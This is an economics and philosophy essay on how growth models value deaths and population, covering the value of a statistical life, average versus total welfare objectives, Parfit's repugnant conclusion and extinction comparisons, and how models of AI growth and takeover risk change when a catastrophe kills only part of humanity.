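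Adding up VSLs across a country causes a similar problem. Martin and Pindyck calculate that the VSLs of all Americans total about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. They conclude that such sums overstate what society would pay to save many lives at once. Converting deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption avoids impossible totals, because consumption cannot fall by more than 100 percent. If half the population died, simple addition would put the loss at 3.5 times everyone's lifetime consumption, while the conversion puts it at 78 percent.

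The VSL is also uncertain, with most estimates ranging from 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption. Studies that Martin and Pindyck cite find $9 million to $13 million from the job choices of married couples, but only $3 million to $4 million from soldiers' decisions to re-enlist. When γ is 2, killing 5 percent of the population is equivalent to a 13 percent fall in consumption if s is 3, and a 33 percent fall if s is 10. Even the lower figure is more than twice the share killed, so the deaths are bad across this whole range, though how bad is uncertain.

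Differences in income raise a further problem, because the VSL is higher for richer people. Martin and Pindyck assume that everyone has the same consumption before the catastrophe, and say their method would be unsuitable for comparing people or countries. If one used it for victims with different incomes and added up the results in dollars, someone who consumes one-fiftieth as much as an American would count one-fiftieth as much.

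Jones's function widens the gap further if one adds up dollars. Under log utility, a year of life is worth about $240,000 to an average American and about $1,700 to someone who consumes $800 a year, so one American year counts as much as 140 years in the poorest countries. The total objective adds up utility instead, which reduces the ratio to about three, since the two people have utilities of 6 and 2.1.

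Available estimates suggest that the dollar value of life varies less with income than Jones's function implies. According to surveys that Martin and Pindyck cite, doubling a person's income raises the value of a statistical life by only 40 to 50 percent. In Jones's function, doubling consumption more than doubles the value of a year of life under log utility and more than quadruples it when γ is 2. Martin and Pindyck note that the economist Louis Kaplow found the weak response to income inconsistent with γ above 1. A function calibrated to Americans may therefore understate how much poor people value their own lives.

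Regulators often avoid these comparisons by using one value for everyone. The US Environmental Protection Agency recommends a single central value of a statistical life for all its programmes, whatever the incomes of the people it protects. A planner could likewise assign the same loss of utility to every death. Total welfare would then no longer be the sum of each person's utility, because the loss from a death would not depend on how well that person lived.

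## Arguments for counting per head and for counting in total

A planner who knows what a year of life is worth must still choose whether to add up people's welfare or average it. Philosophers have mostly argued about this choice using examples about whether people come into existence. A catastrophe raises a different question because its victims are already alive.

### The case for averaging

Many people think that creating an extra happy person does not by itself make the world better. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's phrase, we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This neutrality is a reason to reject the average objective as well as the total one. The average stays the same if the population doubles and everyone still has the same consumption, but it changes if the new people's utility differs from the existing average. For example, if 100 people have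 a utility of 6 and another 100 are born with a utility of 4, the average falls to 5, although nobody is worse off and the new people have good lives. Someone who is neutral about births should judge this outcome to be neither better nor worse.

Another argument for averaging is that we judge a society by how well its members live. Few people would say that a country is doing better than its neighbour just because it has ten times as many people. John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, describes utilitarianism as a political philosophy about how to distribute a community's resources. On this account, utility is a theoretical construct for comparing distributions, and nobody can measure it in people's heads and add it up. This is a reason not to pursue a higher total by creating more people, but it doesn't justify ignoring members of the community who die, since someone killed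 at 40 has not fared well.

The best-known argument against the total objective is Parfit's repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that, under this objective, a large enough gain in the number of lives can make up for any loss in their quality. With log utility and Jones's figures, ten billion people who live like today's Americans have the same total utility as six trillion people with a utility of 0.01, who would each consume about $100 a year. The average objective ranks the population of ten billion higher.

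### Objections to averaging

Averaging avoids that result but can favour creating a miserable person over creating several happy ones. Suppose 100 people each have a utility of 6. Adding one person with a utility of −10, whose life is much worse than no life, lowers the average to 5.84. Adding ten people with a utility of 2 each lowers it to 5.64, so the planner would rather add the miserable person. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) shows that it follows even if a theory gives the average only a little weight alongside the total.

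An exponent between 0 and 1 on population size does not solve the problem. In the original example, an exponent of 0.06 was enough to make one more death count as a loss, but with any exponent below 1, adding people whose lives are worth living can also count as a loss. With ν at one half, adding 100 people with a utility of 0.1 to 100 people with a utility of 6 lowers the score from 60 to 43. Adhami and colleagues make the same point about adding a thousand people whose lives are only slightly worth living.

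Such choices arise once incomes differ, which answers the objection that growth models never present them because everyone alive at a given date has the same consumption. In Adhami and colleagues' figures for 2019, a year of life has a utility of just under 2 in Ethiopia and an average of 2.7 across 101 countries. A planner who averaged over those countries would count the birth of a child with an ordinary Ethiopian life as a loss, even if it affected nobody else.

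The original Egyptology objection does not apply to the average objective in growth models, because that objective includes only people alive at each date, not the long dead. But Huemer notes that a remote society today can take the place of the Egyptians. Whether a birth is good would then depend on how happy people are in a country that has no contact with the child's own.

Average utility does not measure inequality, since it rises by the same amount whether a rich or a poor person gains one unit of utility. If a defender of averaging answered that other people's welfare matters because inequality is bad, that would support a different objective.

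### The case for the total objective

Under the total objective, a life adds the same amount however many other people there are and however well they live. Adhami and colleagues list three principles that together imply this objective, given some technical conditions:

- The Pareto principle holds when the same people exist in both outcomes.
- Society does not prefer inequality.
- Adding a person who values being alive, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse.

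An average over whole lives violates only the principle about adding a person, so the disagreement over whether to use that average or the total is about births.

Parfit also argued that it should not matter which people exist. Suppose one woman can protect her child's health by having a medical treatment, while another can have a healthy child only by postponing pregnancy, which means a different child will be born. Parfit thought the first woman should have the treatment and the second should wait, even though waiting does not benefit any particular child. Adding up whatever makes life worth living gives this answer, but so does averaging it, because the number of children is the same either way.

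Huemer defends the repugnant conclusion itself, using three imaginary worlds.

| World | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101, 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

World A+ contains the million people of world A, all better off, plus others whose lives are worth living. World Z has higher total and average welfare than A+ and no inequality. If the steps from A to A+ and from A+ to Z are both improvements, Z must be better than A. A planner who ranks worlds by average welfare rejects the first step, even though everyone who would exist in either world has a selfish reason to prefer A+ to A.

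Huemer also gives reasons to distrust the feeling that Z is worse than A. People imagine living in each world and would rather live in A. They also find it hard to picture large numbers or to add up many small amounts. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half 50 times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. These biases explain how the intuition could be mistaken, but they don't prove that it is.

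Parfit (2016) looked for a way to keep the value of each life without accepting Z. In his view, every life worth living is good in itself, and the value of such lives adds up without limit, but it is still better for many people to exist with a high quality of life than for any number to exist with lives that are much less good. Huemer had objected to Parfit's earlier view that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, could outweigh any number of lesser benefits. Since Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, and others only slightly inferior to Haydn, it is hard to say where benefits become too small for any number of them to make up for the loss.

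In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), 29 philosophers and economists, including Zuber and Venkatesh, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that the theory's other properties may turn out to be decisive. They agree for different reasons. Some think the intuition against the conclusion is unreliable, some doubt that "a life barely worth living" has a clear meaning, and others point out that the conclusion assumes populations can grow without limit, which may never be possible in practice. They do not endorse the total objective, and they take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable.

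Some of the signatories also argue that averaging has repugnant implications of its own when one adds people to a group whose lives cannot change. Suppose 100 people have a welfare of −10 and nothing can help them. Adding ten people at 100 would raise the average to 0, while adding 1,100 people at 1 would raise it to 0.08. The average is higher with many lives barely worth living than with a few excellent ones. If this argument is right, the repugnant conclusion is a weaker reason to prefer averaging than it first appears.

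### Births and deaths

These arguments mostly concern who should come into existence. When a catastrophe kills 50 of 100 people, all 100 have existed whether or not it happens. If the survivors' consumption does not change, the catastrophe is worse for 50 people and better for nobody. The Pareto principle alone implies that it is a loss, and this principle is compatible with any view about births.

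The average objective violates this principle, as Greaves objected, and can even rise when everyone is worse off. For example, a population might have 50 people with a utility of 5 and 50 with a utility of 7. If the worse-off half die and the survivors' utility falls to 6.9, the average over the living rises from 6 to 6.9.

A planner can be neutral about births and still count deaths as losses, for example by adding up the remaining lifetime utility of everyone already alive. The table applies this rule to the example in which half the people die at 40 instead of 80 and the next generation is half as large as it would have been.

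| Effect of the catastrophe | Average objective | Planner neutral about births | Total objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims lose 40 years each | not counted | −12,000 | −12,000 |
| Survivors are richer | +0.23 a year | about +460 | about +460 |
| 50 people in the next generation are never born | not counted | not counted | −24,000 |
| Overall | gain | about −11,500 | about −35,500 |

The catastrophe is a loss both under the total objective and for a planner who is neutral about births, but the loss is larger under the total objective. If every later generation is also half as large, each one adds another 24,000 units of loss under that objective. After ten generations, missing births account for about 95 percent of the loss. Someone who doubts that a missing birth is a loss should therefore reject most of the total objective's figure, but has no reason to call the catastrophe harmless.

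The total objective has a different problem, because it lets births make up for deaths. A person who dies at 40 loses 240 units of utility, while an additional person who lives to 80 adds 480, so total utility rises if each death leads to one extra birth. For a planner who is neutral about births, the new person does not cancel the loss.

### When deaths also prevent births

According to Martin and Pindyck, economists tend to "value changes in population asymmetrically". Some see population growth as good, either for ethical reasons or because more people produce more technology. Others see it as bad because of crowding and pressure on the environment. But Martin and Pindyck write that social norms treat a fall in population as purely bad.

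However, a population can also shrink because fewer people are born, and the effort that societies put into saving lives is no evidence that fewer births are bad. The average objective cannot distinguish deaths from fewer births, and neither can any other objective that depends only on population and consumption at each date, whatever the number exponent. A model has to track deaths separately to make this distinction.

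In Young's simulation of AIDS in South Africa, a planner who is neutral about births could count the higher living standards as a gain for the people who enjoy them and still count the 18 million deaths as a loss.

The asymmetry is harder to defend when a catastrophe lies far in the future. If the planner counts only people alive today, a plague 120 years from now harms almost nobody who counts. The planner could instead count every early death as a loss, including those of people not yet born, and give no credit for the good years those people live, but this would make births bad. A child with a 1 percent chance of dying at 40 instead of 80 would bring an expected loss of 2.4 units and no gain, so the planner would prefer that the child not be born.

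Neutrality also needs a limit. Huemer objects that if only effects on people who exist anyway matter, a slight benefit to them would justify creating ten billion people who live in constant agony. Limiting neutrality to good lives avoids this, but if a birth with a utility of 4 and a birth with a utility of 6 are each exactly as good as no birth, they must be as good as each other, yet a life at 6 is clearly better. One solution, used by theories with a range of critical levels, is that adding a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either.

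Huemer thinks our different attitudes to births and to existing people reflect a bias. In his example, a friend tells a couple that it would be better not to have a third child because they would be slightly worse off, which sounds reasonable. They have the child anyway, and twenty years later, at dinner with the family, the friend says it would have been better if their daughter Sally had never been born. This sounds outrageous, although Huemer argues that it is the same claim in the past tense. Even if Huemer is right that we undervalue births, the example does not weaken the case for counting deaths, because Sally now has a life to lose and the friend could regret her birth without thinking her death would be harmless.

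The asymmetry is therefore coherent for a catastrophe that happens soon, because nearly all the victims are already alive. For later catastrophes, a planner needs a view about the value of people not yet born.

### Climate policy and growth statistics

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has written that the choice between total and average well-being "will make a great difference" to conclusions about climate policy. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, quote this passage and give reasons to think the choice may matter less than the panel suggests.

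Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, use DICE, a leading model of the economy and the climate, to calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage in today's dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Under the total objective, this cost in 2025 is 85 percent higher with the United Nations' high population projection than with its low one, compared with only 5 percent higher under the average objective. Climate change hurts more people when the future population is larger, and the total objective counts this directly. Under the average objective, the cost rises mainly because of the extra emissions, which build up later. Under the total objective, switching between the projections affects policy about as much as changing the discount rate ρ from 1.5 to 0.1 percent.

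In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017) study a risk of extinction that rises with temperature. They compare continued growth in emissions with policies that limit warming to 3 °C or 2 °C. Their objective multiplies average utility over all generations by the number of people who ever live, raised to a power between 0 and 1. This exponent works like the number exponent but applies to everyone in all generations together. They tried values in steps of 0.1, and the table shows the lowest at which the 2 °C policy is best when γ is 1.5. At lower values the 3 °C policy is best.

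| Added yearly risk of extinction per degree of warming above 1 °C | Lowest exponent at which 2 °C is best |
|---|---|
| None | none (3 °C is always best) |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.4 |
| 2 to 3 in a million | 0.2 |
| 4 to 9 in a million | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 or more | 0 |

Ethical views about population size affect the choice of policy when the risk of extinction is small, but at higher risks even a planner who maximizes average welfare chooses the 2 °C policy. Later generations in the model are richer, so their existence raises the average. *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023) finds that the best limit on total emissions becomes stricter as the preference for large populations grows, though this preference has almost no effect when aversion to inequality is extreme. In the 2017 model,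 humanity either survives with its population intact or dies out, so the model does not test the average objective on a partial population loss.

Whether growth statistics measure average or total welfare changes which countries count as successful. Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Japan's population grew by only 30 percent while Mexico's tripled. Adhami and colleagues find that Mexico's total welfare grew by 8.6 percent a year and that Japan falls by this measure to the 32nd percentile of countries, below the United States. They do not claim that the total objective is correct, and they respond to the repugnant conclusion by noting that their results involve only people who have lived, not arbitrarily large populations.

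These results depend on treating births and longer lives alike. An American needs nearly 5 percent more consumption to accept a 1 percent shorter life, and Adhami and colleagues assume that the same person would need as much to accept a 1 percent chance of never having been born. Wage data support only the figure for a shorter life. In a separate exercise, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (*Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare*, 2025) follow each age group from year to year to separate the contributions of birth rates and death rates to population growth. A planner who is neutral about births would count only the contribution of falling death rates.

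## Losing almost everyone compared with losing everyone

Under the average objective, a catastrophe can score higher the more people it kills, as long as someone survives. The effect is clearest in a fully automated economy, where output does not fall when people die and the survivors share all of it.

### The jump at extinction

This example again uses 100 people with log utility starting at 6, and output that depends only on capital. If a fraction ψ of them dies, each survivor consumes 1/(1 − ψ) and has a utility of 6 − log(1 − ψ). For a loss of 99.99 percent, the example uses 10,000 people with one survivor and divides the total by 100 to match the original population.

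| Share killed | Consumption per survivor | Average utility | Total utility per 100 original people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 600 |
| 50% | 2 | 6.7 | 335 |
| 90% | 10 | 8.3 | 83 |
| 99% | 100 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 15.2 | 0.15 |
| 100% | – | 0 by convention | 0 |

As more people die, total utility shrinks smoothly towards zero, while average utility rises until the last person dies and then drops to zero. If one person out of 8 billion survived, the average would be about 29, and that person's death would bring it to 0.

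When γ is 2, utility cannot exceed 7, so the survivors gain much less from the deaths. Average welfare is 6.5 after a loss of half the population, 6.9 after 90 percent and 6.99 after 99 percent. It approaches 7 as the population shrinks further, then drops to 0 at extinction. Total welfare falls from 600 to 325, 69 and 7 after the same three losses.

A planner who looks ahead would not want a single survivor, because that person could not have children. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe could end the species without killing everybody, if the survivors could not sustain themselves or reproduce. A planner with the average objective would therefore prefer the smallest population that can keep itself going.

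The jump occurs only when the number exponent ν is zero. With any positive exponent, the score falls to zero gradually as the last survivors die, because a power of the population eventually shrinks faster than log utility grows. But if the exponent is small, the score still rises through enormous losses before it falls. In the automated economy, the score is highest when 98 percent of people die if ν is 0.1, and when about 6,700 of 8 billion people remain if ν is 0.05. Every death lowers the score only when ν is above 0.17.

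### The average of nobody

Average welfare is total welfare divided by the number of people. When nobody is left, the average is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, leave empty worlds out of their comparison of moral theories because average utilitarianism does not evaluate them.

A growth model still needs a welfare value for the years after extinction. Growiec and Prettner use zero, as does Jones, because that is the value they give to being dead. Using zero for the average welfare of an empty world is a further assumption, and when the objective is average welfare, the whole loss from extinction comes from that assumption.

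The size of the jump therefore depends on where utility is set to zero, unlike the effect of a partial loss. With log utility and Jones's figures, extinction lowers utility by 6 units a year. With zero set at subsistence, as in Growiec and Prettner, it lowers utility by about 11. Under the plain utility function, which has no constant, extinction counts as an improvement when γ is above 1.

The other two averages need no such assumption. The prior-population average falls smoothly to zero. The lifetime average is also defined after extinction, because it includes the lives of the people who died. If all 100 people die at age 40, the lifetime average is 240. If 99 die at that age and the last person lives to 80 on the output of the automated economy, it is 244, leaving aside anyone born later.

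When the average covers all lives, past and future, the loss from extinction can be roughly proportional to the number of future people. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when a choice leaves a large enough "background population" unaffected, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes as critical-level utilitarianism does, with the background's average welfare as the threshold. Suppose a million past lives have an average welfare of 100. Adding 100 future lives at 480 raises the overall average by 0.038, and adding 1,000 raises it by 0.38. The second gain is almost ten times the first, and it would be exactly ten times under a total objective with a threshold of 100.

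The growth models average only over the people alive at each date, so past people are not included in the average after extinction. If the models counted animals too, there would still be lives to average over after human extinction, and the jump would depend on how well the animals lived.

### Deaths in exchange for a lower risk of extinction

Suppose humanity faces a 1 percent chance of extinction, and a planner can remove it only by allowing a catastrophe that kills part of the population. If the survivors' consumption does not change, a planner who maximizes expected average utility would accept the deaths of everyone except the few people needed to continue the species. The deaths do not lower average utility, and removing the risk raises its expected value from 5.94 to 6. The planner would still accept the catastrophe if the survivors lost 5.8 percent of their consumption.

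In the automated economy, this planner would want the deaths even if there were no risk to remove. A catastrophe that kills 99 percent raises the average from 6 to 10.6, so the planner would choose it even if it had up to a 43 percent chance of killing everyone instead. When γ is 2, the limit is 14 percent. The planner would accept the same risk of extinction for a technology that made everyone a hundred times richer, because a hundredfold rise in consumption per person raises average welfare by the same amount whether it comes from growth or from deaths.

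If the survivors' consumption stayed the same and the population never recovered, a planner maximizing total welfare would accept the deaths of at most 1 percent of people to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction. If the population did recover, the planner would accept many more deaths.

### Peace, a war that kills 99 percent and a war that kills everyone

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. Each is worse than the one before. He thought most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he believed the difference between 99 and 100 percent is "very much greater".

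The argument depends on how long humanity might last. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of its possible history is still ahead. A war that spares 1 percent of people may allow that future to happen.

Parfit expected two groups to agree that losing everyone would be far worse than losing almost everyone. Classical utilitarians would point to the happiness that future people would have had. The second group sees little value in a sum of happiness but cares about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expects the highest achievements to come in later centuries. Growth models have no term for such achievements, except where they raise consumption, so the models leave out most of what this group thinks extinction would destroy.

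The average objective, with an empty world valued at zero, also puts the greater difference between 99 and 100 percent dying, because it gives no weight to the deaths of the first 99 percent. If survivors' consumption stays the same, average welfare falls only when the last 1 percent die. A planner who counts only people already alive puts the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, since that war kills 99 times as many people as the further step to extinction.

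### If the population recovers

If the planner maximizes total welfare, the comparison depends on whether the population grows back and how much the planner discounts the future. Suppose that under peace there are always 100 people, each with a utility of 6 a year. At a discount rate of 1 percent, total welfare is then 600/0.01 = 60,000.

If 99 people die and the population never recovers, one person's worth of utility remains each year, which adds up to 600. The war reduces total utility by 59,400, and extinction would reduce it by only another 600.

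Now let the population grow by 2 percent a year until it reaches 100 again, which takes 230 years. (A single person stands here for 1 percent of a large population.) The years of regrowth add 5,400 units of discounted utility and all the years after them add 6,000, so 11,400 remain. The war now costs 48,600, and extinction would cost another 11,400. In general, if a share s of the population survives and regrows at rate r, the share of total welfare that remains is

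(r·s^(ρ/r) − ρ·s)/(r − ρ),

as long as r and ρ differ. The table divides the whole loss from extinction between the two steps.

| Assumptions | Peace to 99% killed | 99% to 100% killed |
|---|---|---|
| No regrowth, any discount rate | 99% | 1% |
| Regrowth at 2% a year, ρ = 2% | 94% | 6% |
| Regrowth at 2% a year, ρ = 1% | 81% | 19% |
| Regrowth at 2% a year, ρ = 0.2% | 30% | 70% |
| Regrowth at 2% a year, no discounting, a billion years | less than 0.0001% | almost 100% |

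The last row is closest to Parfit's argument. The partial loss reduces welfare by as much as 181 years without any people would, while extinction reduces it by as much as a billion such years. With discounting, Parfit's answer holds only when ρ is below about 0.4 percent.

The example assumes that the population grows by 2 percent a year after the catastrophe, but a nuclear war could ruin harvests and leave survivors too scattered to recover quickly, or at all. If the population grew by only half a percent a year, recovery would take more than 900 years. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, the step from killing 99 percent of people to killing everyone would then account for 26 percent of the loss from extinction, instead of 70 percent. The example also leaves out any change in survivors' income.

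Parfit rejected discounting future harms and benefits just because they come later. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a billion deaths in 400 years count for about as much as three or four deaths next year. Parfit put the figure at less than one and called the conclusion outrageous. But he accepted that planners should give less weight to events that are less likely to happen, and one reason future people may never live is that humanity may die out first.

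Growiec and Prettner work out the discount rate this implies in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). In their model, a person faces a yearly risk m of dying and humanity faces a yearly risk M of extinction. Someone who cares only about their own consumption discounts at roughly m + M and has no reason to distinguish the two risks. A family that cares equally about all its descendants discounts at M alone if births keep its size constant. If the objective is average welfare, the rate is also M, whatever the birth and death rates.

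If M is the only reason to discount, the table can also be read as a table of extinction risks. When humanity faces a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, the future after a war is worth relatively little, because it would probably have ended soon anyway. Growiec and Prettner call this a paradox because a greater threat of extinction gives people less reason to invest in preventing it. The result depends on M never changing. If people could permanently remove the risk, the later future would count for more.

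### Extinction risk and the death of a tenth of humanity

Regrowth also removes the equivalence in Jones's model between the death of 10 percent of people and a 10 percent risk of extinction. If the population regrows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 1 percent, a population that loses a tenth of its members recovers in just over five years and loses 0.26 percent of total welfare. The risk of extinction reduces expected total welfare by 10 percent, or 38 times as much. The two remain equivalent for a planner who counts only people already alive.

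If the population recovers after a catastrophe, a planner who maximizes total welfare would accept more deaths to reduce the risk of extinction than it first seemed. On the same assumptions, the planner would accept the deaths of 19 percent of humanity to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, compared with 1 percent when the population does not recover. Without discounting, and with a billion years ahead, the planner would accept the deaths of 99 percent of humanity to remove an extinction risk of about 1 in 5.5 million.

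A planner can therefore be willing to sacrifice almost everyone for a small reduction in extinction risk under either the total or the average objective. Under the total objective, this requires a long future, a low discount rate and a population that recovers, and the gains must outweigh the loss from each death. The average objective requires none of these conditions and does not count the deaths themselves as a loss. Someone who finds the sacrifice unacceptable in both cases has a reason to give existing people more weight than either objective does, or to limit what a planner may do to them.

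### How people judge the two steps

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of people, and one that immediately kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible, and replaced "peace" and "nuclear war" with neutral wording. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third.

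In a British sample, 257 people answered this plain version, and 213 of them gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213 (23 percent) thought the difference between 80 and 100 percent was greater, so Parfit was right about most people, at least in this sample.

Other participants answered one of four altered versions, assigned at random. One was about zebras instead of humans. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could recover from a partial loss and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In the last, humanity would have a very long and much happier future unless it went extinct, and if 80 percent of people were killed, it would first return to its original size.

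The researchers repeated the experiment with an American sample. They also repeated the plain and happy-future versions with Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share of participants with the expected ranking who thought the difference between 80 and 100 percent was greater.

| Version | British sample | American sample | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
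|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Unable to have children | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the long-term future. In both general samples, the reminder roughly doubled the share of participants who saw the greater difference between 80 and 100 percent, which supports this conclusion. The evidence from the version without deaths is weaker, because its results did not differ significantly from those of the plain version in the American sample. Most American participants given the version without deaths still saw the greater difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent, so concern about deaths cannot be the whole explanation.

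The answers to the plain version do not show that people reject the total objective, because the question does not mention recovery. Under that objective, if the population never regrows, killing the first 80 percent of people accounts for 80 percent of the loss from extinction. With regrowth at 2 percent and a discount rate of 1 percent, it accounts for only 31 percent. Participants may therefore have disagreed about what would happen next rather than about what matters. The happy-future version specifies what happens next, but it also describes a better life and adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so we cannot tell which of these changes affected people's answers.

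The rankings also don't test the average objective directly, since participants learned nothing about the survivors' incomes. But 83 percent of the British participants and 88 percent of the Americans who saw the plain version ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last. In a fully automated economy, a planner maximizing average utility would rank the deaths of 80 percent of people first.

No independent team appears to have repeated the question about the two differences. In the closest later work, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people whether extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 66 and 70 percent said yes in three surveys, compared with 78 percent of Americans in an earlier study by Schubert and colleagues. The lower share may be due to the answer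 options, because the later surveys included "neither good nor bad" and the earlier one allowed only "bad" or "not bad".

Coleman and colleagues also found that the reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. People recognize long-term losses when a survey lists them. Yet Americans ranked preventing extinction below improving healthcare, education, and law and order, and below reducing poverty and homelessness. In one survey, the median American thought the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30 percent before preventing it became society's highest priority.

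## How AI growth models treat population and what partial loss does to their results

Economists' growth models for weighing advanced AI against catastrophe usually assume that either everyone dies or nobody does. Maximizing average welfare and maximizing total welfare then lead to almost the same decision. If only some people die, the two objectives lead to different decisions, and the results can range from near-zero tolerance of risk to accepting the deaths of almost everyone.

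### Why population drops out of Jones's model

In the simple model in Jones, whose journal version is *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), a planner decides for how many years T to run a powerful AI system. Each year of use raises consumption per person at the rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. Expected welfare is

e^(−δT) · N · u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ,

which is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the total welfare of N people who then consume c₀e^(gT) a year forever. All N people gain from growth if humanity survives, and all N die if it does not. N therefore multiplies every possible plan by the same amount and has no effect on the best T. Replacing N with N^ν would make no difference either, so the model gives the same advice for every number exponent, including zero.

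The planner should stop running the AI system when v(c), the value of a year of life, has risen to g/δ. Jones assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year (g) at a 1 percent annual risk of extinction (δ), so the planner stops when v reaches 10. Under log utility, v takes 40 years to rise from today's v of 6 to 10. Consumption rises 55-fold over that time, and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. When γ is 2, v reaches 10 after four and a half years, and the planner accepts a 4 percent chance of extinction for a 57 percent rise in consumption. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up". If the annual risk were 2 percent, g/δ would be 5, which is below today's v, and the planner would never switch the system on.

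Suppose that each year of use kills 1 percent of the population for certain, instead of carrying a 1 percent risk of killing everyone. After T years, N·e^(−δT) people remain. The formula for total welfare is the same as before, so under log utility a planner who maximizes total welfare would let a third of humanity die for the 55-fold rise in consumption. For other values of the exponent ν, the stopping point becomes v(c) = g/(νδ), and the number of deaths the planner accepts depends heavily on ν.

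| Number exponent ν | Share of humanity killed before the planner stops, log utility | Same, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (total objective) | 33% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 23% |
| 0 (average objective) | no limit | no limit |

The table leaves out what survivors inherit, but this omission makes little difference under the total objective. Including inheritance would raise the first figure from 33 to 37 percent in a fully automated economy, where each death frees everything that person would have consumed.

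### One discount rate for every objective

Growiec and Prettner compare a world where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year with one where it grows much faster after an AI takeover. In a takeover, AI systems make society's main decisions and humans can no longer interfere. Their welfare formula has no population term, and they describe it as the average objective "at face value".

In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 30 percent. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28 percent. (One passage in the April 2026 version misprints this as 0.0028 percent.) The limit is 45 percent under log utility and about 1 in 87,000 when γ is 2.

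Growiec and Prettner also find that, in the preferred case, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is equivalent to the 0.28 percent result. Utility is already close to its maximum, so each year contributes about the same amount before discounting, and at a 3 percent discount rate the years after year 196 make up 0.28 percent of all future welfare.

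The choice between the average and total objectives barely changes how much extinction risk is tolerated. With population growth of 1 percent a year, switching from average to total only lowers the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent, and by their formula the tolerated risk falls from 0.28 to 0.27 percent.

Growiec and Prettner attach a condition to changing only the discount rate: population growth must not depend on whether society adopts the risky AI. A partial population loss violates the condition, because population falls only if society adopts AI. Suppose that AI kills a fraction ψ at the moment of takeover. Population at date t is then (1 − ψ)N₀e^(nt) with AI and N₀e^(nt) without it. Changing the discount rate accounts for e^(nt), which appears in both, but a factor of (1 − ψ)^ν remains on the AI side of the comparison. If the catastrophe has probability p and survivors' consumption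 grows as it would have anyway, the planner accepts AI when

p · [1 − (1 − ψ)^ν] ≤ 0.28%.

For a catastrophe that kills half the population, the highest acceptable probability is 0.56 percent under the total objective and 0.96 percent when ν is one half. Under the average objective, the left side is zero, so any probability is acceptable. If AI were certain to kill people, a planner with the total objective would accept it only if it killed no more than 0.28 percent of the population, or about 22 million out of 8 billion. If half the population were certain to die later, this would be acceptable only if the deaths came at least 173 years after the takeover, compared with 196 years for extinction.

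The share of consumption that the planner would give up to avoid catastrophe changes in the same way. With log utility and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 10 percent chance of losing half the population, a planner with the total objective would give up 65 percent, while one with the average objective would give up nothing. If the survivors inherited the output of a fully automated economy, the planner with the average objective would give up nearly 7 percent of consumption every year to keep that 10 percent chance.

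### Total consumption or consumption per person

That last result assumes that utility depends on consumption per person, but Growiec and Prettner write their equations in terms of total consumption. They define C as "humanity's consumption", and C is also what remains of total output after investment. Their general formula likewise applies the utility function to the sum of everyone's consumption. Read literally, their average objective is the utility of total consumption, regardless of how many people share it.

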